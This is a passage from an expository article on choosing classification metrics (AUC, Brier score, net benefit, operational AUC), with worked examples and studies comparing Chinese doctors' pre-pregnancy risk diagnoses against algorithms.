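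| Loans | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Each model's AUC is 1/2 plus a tenth of the sum of its row, which gives 0.80 for A and 0.72 for B. But a lender with funds for three loans would lend to two repayers and a defaulter using model A, and to three repayers using model B. Model A has the higher AUC because it ranks people better than B does further down the list, where this lender makes no loans.

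### Hand's objection and the reply

David Hand's objection, from 2009, concerns users who decide by cost. Suppose that a user with risk threshold θ loses θ for each false positive and 1 − θ for each missed positive, and always acts when the predicted risk is above θ. For a calibrated model in a population where half the cases are positive, the AUC equals

1 − 2 × (average loss),

where the average runs over thresholds drawn from the model's own predictions. A model that often predicts 30% thus gives a lot of weight to users whose threshold is 30%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, put the objection this way: the model itself determines how much it matters to miss a cancer or release a guilty person.

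The earlier comparison of AUC and Brier score used two calibrated models, one forecasting 0.3 or 0.7 and the other 0, 0.5 or 1. Their average losses below show how odd the result can be.

| User's threshold | Two-value model | Three-value model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the two-value model, the AUC averages the loss over thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, which gives an average loss of 0.15 and an AUC of 0.70. For the three-value model, it puts eight tenths of the weight on a threshold of 0.5 and the rest on 0 and 1, which gives an average loss of 0.16 and an AUC of 0.68. If we used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 for both models, the three-value model would have the lower average loss, 0.12 against 0.15. If we used the three-value model's thresholds for both, the two-value model would have the lower average loss, 0.12 against 0.16. Because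 the AUC uses different thresholds for each model, it compares average losses for different users.

Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that the AUC has another reading, in which the weights do not depend on the model. As Baranovski explains, they suppose that the user sets the cutoff at the score of a randomly chosen case, whatever the costs are, and that the costs are drawn uniformly. A random case's score is equally likely to be at any position in the ranking, so this user is equally likely to act on any share of the population. Averaged over those shares, the proportion of wrong decisions is

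1/2 − 2π(1 − π)(AUC − 1/2).

This is 40% for the two-value model and 41% for the three-value model. The comparison is now fair because both models have the same user.

Hand's calculation and the reply are both correct, but they assume different users. Hand's user knows how bad each kind of error is and sets a risk threshold accordingly, like a doctor deciding whether one patient needs a biopsy. The user in the reply picks at random what share of the cases to act on and ignores how bad the errors are. A hospital that must fill a varying number of beds is a little like this, though it would rarely be as likely to admit 90% of patients as 10%.

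Flores and colleagues use the same distinction to choose a measure for each kind of decision. They ask whether the user can decide each case separately or has a fixed number of places, and whether the user already knows the threshold or the number of places when choosing the model.

| | Known in advance | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Each case decided separately | Net benefit | Brier score, log loss |
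| Fixed number of places | Share of positives among those chosen | AUC |

They consider separate decisions with an uncertain threshold the most common situation in practice. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, extract the measures used in 2,610 papers at three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the general machine learning conference and at one on fairness, where more than half the papers used it. The AUC was the most common at a conference on health. The Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers and log loss in fewer than 5%. Accuracy is net benefit for someone who considers the two errors equally bad, which few doctors or judges do.

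### Measures with fixed weights

Hand's remedy, the H-measure, uses one distribution of costs for all models and gives each model its best cutoff at each cost, so it depends only on the ROC curve, the prevalence and the chosen distribution. If every risk threshold gets equal weight, comparing H-measures is equivalent to comparing Brier scores after recalibration. For two models with the same features and concave curves, that means comparing their grouping losses. So a ROC criterion can measure closeness to η after recalibration if it uses the same weights for every model. Someone still has to choose those weights, and a different choice can reverse the order of two models whose curves cross.

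Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, avoids averaging. For a user with risk threshold θ it equals

π·TPR − (1 − π)·FPR × θ/(1 − θ),

the true positives per person minus the false positives per person, with each false positive counted at the rate that the threshold implies. At θ = 20%, the user considers one true positive worth four false positives. In the uniform population, treating everyone with η above 20% has a net benefit of 0.40, while treating everybody has 0.375. The difference is worth 25 extra true positives per 1,000 people at no extra cost in false positives. Medical researchers usually plot net benefit against the threshold and compare models over the range that doctors would consider.

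Net benefit applies the user's threshold to the reported probability, so it falls when a model is miscalibrated near that threshold. At a threshold of 50%, net benefit is 0.25 for the four-step model and 0.21 for x².

Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score is unsuitable for clinical work because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues agree with this objection but keep the averaging, restricting it to a plausible interval of thresholds. Suppose a clinic knows only that its threshold will be between 40% and 60%. Over that interval, the average loss is 0.15 for the two-value model and 0.18 for the three-value model, so the clinic should choose the two-value model. The three-value model has the better full Brier score (0.20 against 0.21) because it is better at more extreme thresholds.

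Baranovski proposes the policy Youden index for users who already have a policy. It is the share of positives that the policy acts on minus the share of negatives it acts on. For the lender with three loans, it is 0.2 for model A and 0.6 for model B. If the policy is uncertain, he weights each cutoff by how much the probability of acting rises there. Computing the index doesn't require probabilities or costs.

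He first tried another measure, which uses only the pairs of one repayer and one defaulter that the policy separates by approving one and not the other. The measure is the share of these pairs in which the policy approves the repayer. It can mislead when the policy approves different numbers of applicants under different models. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 70%. The lender then approves one repayer and no defaulters with model C, and three repayers and one defaulter with model D. C separates 5 pairs, all correctly, and D separates 14, 12 of them correctly. The share is 100% for C and 86% for D, although D finds two more repayers for one more defaulter. The policy Youden index is 0.2 for C and 0.4 for D.

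However, the index gives the two classes equal weight, which is an assumption about costs. With five repayers and five defaulters, one default cancels one repaid loan. Lenders usually lose far more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan. D is the better model only if a default costs less than twice what a repaid loan earns. Baranovski gives a version that includes the cost ratio, for users who know it. If the number of loans is fixed, the choice of model doesn't depend on this ratio, because a better model can only replace defaulters with repayers.

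### When places are scarce and people may not come

In the lender's case only the top of the ranking matters, but *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes services where the order at the top does not matter. An algorithm flags people, and the service encourages them to ask for help. Some of them do, and so do some people who were not flagged. If too many people ask, the service allocates its places at random.

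In one of their examples, 100 people have true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm ranks them perfectly. A person asks for help with probability 0.6 if flagged and 0.1 if not. The service has 20 places.

| People flagged | Expected requests | Expected positives served |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 9.75 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 14.0 |

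Flagging the top 10% leaves places empty. Flagging the top 20% fills them exactly, but low-risk people who came unprompted take 8 of the 20. It's better to flag slightly more people and turn some of them away, because the newly flagged people still have a higher average risk than the unprompted ones. The best share is about 29%, which stays the same with fewer places and rises with more. The order of people within the top 29% therefore makes no difference to the service, although it affects the AUC.

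So when two curves cross, the model with the higher AUC can be the wrong one to deploy. Chan and colleagues replace the AUC with an "operational" version, which averages the positives served over the capacities the service expects, using the best threshold for each capacity. This picks the right model by construction if the service has good estimates of its capacity and of how people respond to being flagged.

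They tested the idea in a simulation based on 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals. In it, algorithms predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and physician assistants can check a limited number of patients per shift. With both models at their best thresholds, one with an AUC of 0.806 got up to 22.8% more patients treated in time than one with an AUC of 0.826. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of what the best threshold achieved, so a poor threshold could do more harm than a poor choice of model. These are the largest gaps in the simulation, and no hospital has yet tested whether they occur in practice.

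Chan and colleagues make the same objection to choosing by squared error, and the uniform population shows why they are right. A model that predicts 1/4 + x/2 gives probabilities that are too close to 1/2, and its mean squared distance from η is four times that of the four-step model. But it ranks everyone correctly, so it is the better model for a service that flags the 29% of people with the highest scores. The flagged people have an average risk of 0.855 with this model and 0.841 with the four-step model, which gives many people the same score, so the service has to choose among some of them at random.

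### Choosing on a limited test set

These comparisons all assume that the curves are known exactly. In practice, people estimate them from a test set, and a measure that fits the decision perfectly can still be a poor guide if its estimate is noisy. This is the best practical argument for the AUC. Feng and colleagues cite Huang and Ling (2005), who argued on theoretical and empirical grounds for choosing models by AUC rather than accuracy.

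To see how the advantage arises, suppose half the cases are positive and each model's scores are normally distributed within each class, with the same spread in both. The class averages are 1.1 standard deviations apart for the better model and 1.0 for the worse one, so their ROC curves don't cross. Both models are calibrated, and each is tested on a separate set of 1,000 cases.

| Measure | Better model | Worse model | Chance of choosing the better model |
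|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best cutoff | 0.709 | 0.691 | 80% |
| AUC | 0.782 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Brier score | 0.190 | 0.199 | 85% |

Even someone who cares only about accuracy would do better to choose by AUC here. Accuracy depends only on which side of the cutoff each case falls, whereas the AUC and the Brier score use more of the information in the scores.

The Brier score does as well as the AUC only because both models are calibrated. If the better model were overconfident, with all its log-odds doubled, its Brier score would be 0.203, worse than the other model's 0.199, but its AUC would not change. A team that plans to recalibrate the model it chooses should therefore compare Brier scores after recalibration, or use the AUC. The AUC's advantage over accuracy also depends on the ROC curves not crossing. If they cross, a larger test set makes the AUC more likely to pick the model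 with the larger area, but the user may need the other model.

### Why a group of experts falls below the curve

Researchers also use ROC curves to compare models with people. A group of doctors can have a point well below the optimal curve even if they all know η, because they may use different cutoffs.

Suppose two doctors in the uniform population see equal numbers of similar patients. One diagnoses only when η is above 0.9, so her false positive rate is 0.01 and her true positive rate is 0.19. The other diagnoses whenever η is above 0.1, so his rates are 0.81 and 0.99. Both points are on the optimal curve. Their average has a false positive rate of 0.41 and a true positive rate of 0.59, while the optimal curve reaches a true positive rate of 0.87 at the same false positive rate. The optimal curve bends downwards, so the average of two different points on it always lies below it. An algorithm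 that used these two cutoffs on alternate patients would have the same average rates as the doctors.

A single doctor whose cutoff varies with the patient can even look worse than guessing. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, construct a doctor who knows that η = x but whose cutoff rises so steeply with x that she acts only on the half of patients with the lowest risk. Her true positive rate is 0.25 and her false positive rate is 0.75. (The paper gives 1/8 and 3/8, which omits the division by the prevalence.) Real doctors' cutoffs may also rise with risk. In their 2019 paper, Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may hesitate to label older couples high-risk, although the risk of an abnormal birth rises with age, because they fear discouraging healthy couples from having a child.

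### Doctors and an algorithm in China's pre-pregnancy check-ups

The 2019 paper covers 192,551 couples in Henan province and the 1,526 doctors who assessed them. About 2.2% of the pregnancies ended badly. A neural network trained on 282 features had an AUC of 0.677, and the point for the doctors combined was well below its ROC curve.

The paper tests whether different cutoffs could explain this by training a second network to predict the doctors' diagnoses, then using its output to predict the births. If all the doctors knew η and differed only in cutoffs unrelated to the patient's features, a patient with a higher η would be more likely to get a high-risk diagnosis. The predicted diagnosis would then be an increasing function of η and have the optimal ROC curve. Its AUC was only 0.533, so differences in strictness between doctors can't be the whole explanation. Either the doctors misjudged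 risks or their cutoffs varied with their patients' features, and we can't tell which from the curve.

The paper offers some evidence that doctors vary their cutoffs. It kept only the doctors who did at least as well as the algorithm, and split their patients by whether the couple had had a bad pregnancy outcome before. The doctors' point was on or slightly above the algorithm's curve in each group, but below it when the groups were combined. We would expect this if doctors use a different cutoff for couples with a bad history. But because the paper chose the doctors by their results, they were likely to look good in the separate groups anyway.

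The 2024 study, published in *Management Science*, used data from across China and compared the algorithm with each doctor individually, which avoids the problem of averaging across doctors. Of the 1,137,010 couples with usable records, 5.4% had an abnormal birth. The study kept the 584 doctors with more than 300 patients each, who had seen 584,181 couples. It used part of the data to train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and another part to draw the forest's ROC curve and measure each doctor's two error rates. It used the remaining 175,520 cases for the final test.

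With a few hundred patients per doctor and few abnormal births, a doctor's measured point can be far from the true one. Feng and colleagues therefore calculated a range of plausible points for each doctor. They replaced a doctor with the algorithm only if some single threshold had at least a 95% probability of beating the doctor on both rates. A point that is better on both rates is better however the two errors are weighted, so they did not need to know how bad each doctor considered each error. For the same reason, a model whose ROC curve dominates another's is a safe choice between the two.

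The procedure replaced 269 of the 584 doctors, or 46%. The table shows the results on the final test cases.

| Who decides | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Algorithm for 269 doctors, the other doctors as before | 0.186 | 0.332 |

If 5% of births are abnormal, then among 10,000 couples the doctors would identify 113 of the 500 abnormal births and raise about 1,960 false alarms. The combination would identify 166 and raise about 1,760. The doctors' combined rates are barely better than choosing couples at random. But averaging alone could produce such rates, because some doctors diagnosed nearly everyone as high-risk and others almost nobody.

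The number of replaced doctors depends heavily on the burden of proof. A more conservative method replaced 175 doctors. When the study reversed the rule and kept a doctor only if strong evidence showed that the doctor was better than the algorithm, it kept 6 or 7. Doctors with more patients were also more likely to be replaced, mainly because their error rates can be estimated more precisely. The 269 doctors are therefore those with clear evidence against them, and the true number below the curve could be considerably larger.

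The averaging problem also arose when the algorithm replaced doctors. The study gave each replaced doctor's patients a threshold suited to that doctor's habits, so the algorithm used many thresholds. Even when it replaced all 584 doctors, the combined point was below the algorithm's curve. A single threshold for everyone would have put the point on the curve, but it would have imposed the same judgment about how bad each type of error is on every clinic.

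The improvement in the two rates doesn't depend on any theory of how doctors think, but the conclusion that the replaced doctors had worse information requires each doctor to use the same cutoff for all patients. The 2019 paper gave reasons to doubt that assumption. Feng and colleagues found no strong evidence that doctors with high false positive rates had riskier patients, but that check compares doctors with one another, and a doctor could still vary the cutoff among his own patients. Judging diagnoses by outcomes may also be unfair to doctors whose advice works. If a couple responds to a high-risk diagnosis by getting treatment and has a healthy baby, the diagnosis counts as a false positive.

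Doctors can also have information that the algorithm lacks. Feng and colleagues simulated 2,000 doctors and gave all of them a feature hidden from the algorithm. 750 used it correctly, and the other 1,250 misread one of the other features. Replacing only the doctors who were clearly worse than the algorithm produced a combined point above the algorithm's curve, which the algorithm alone could not have reached. With the real doctors, they found no combination above the curve.
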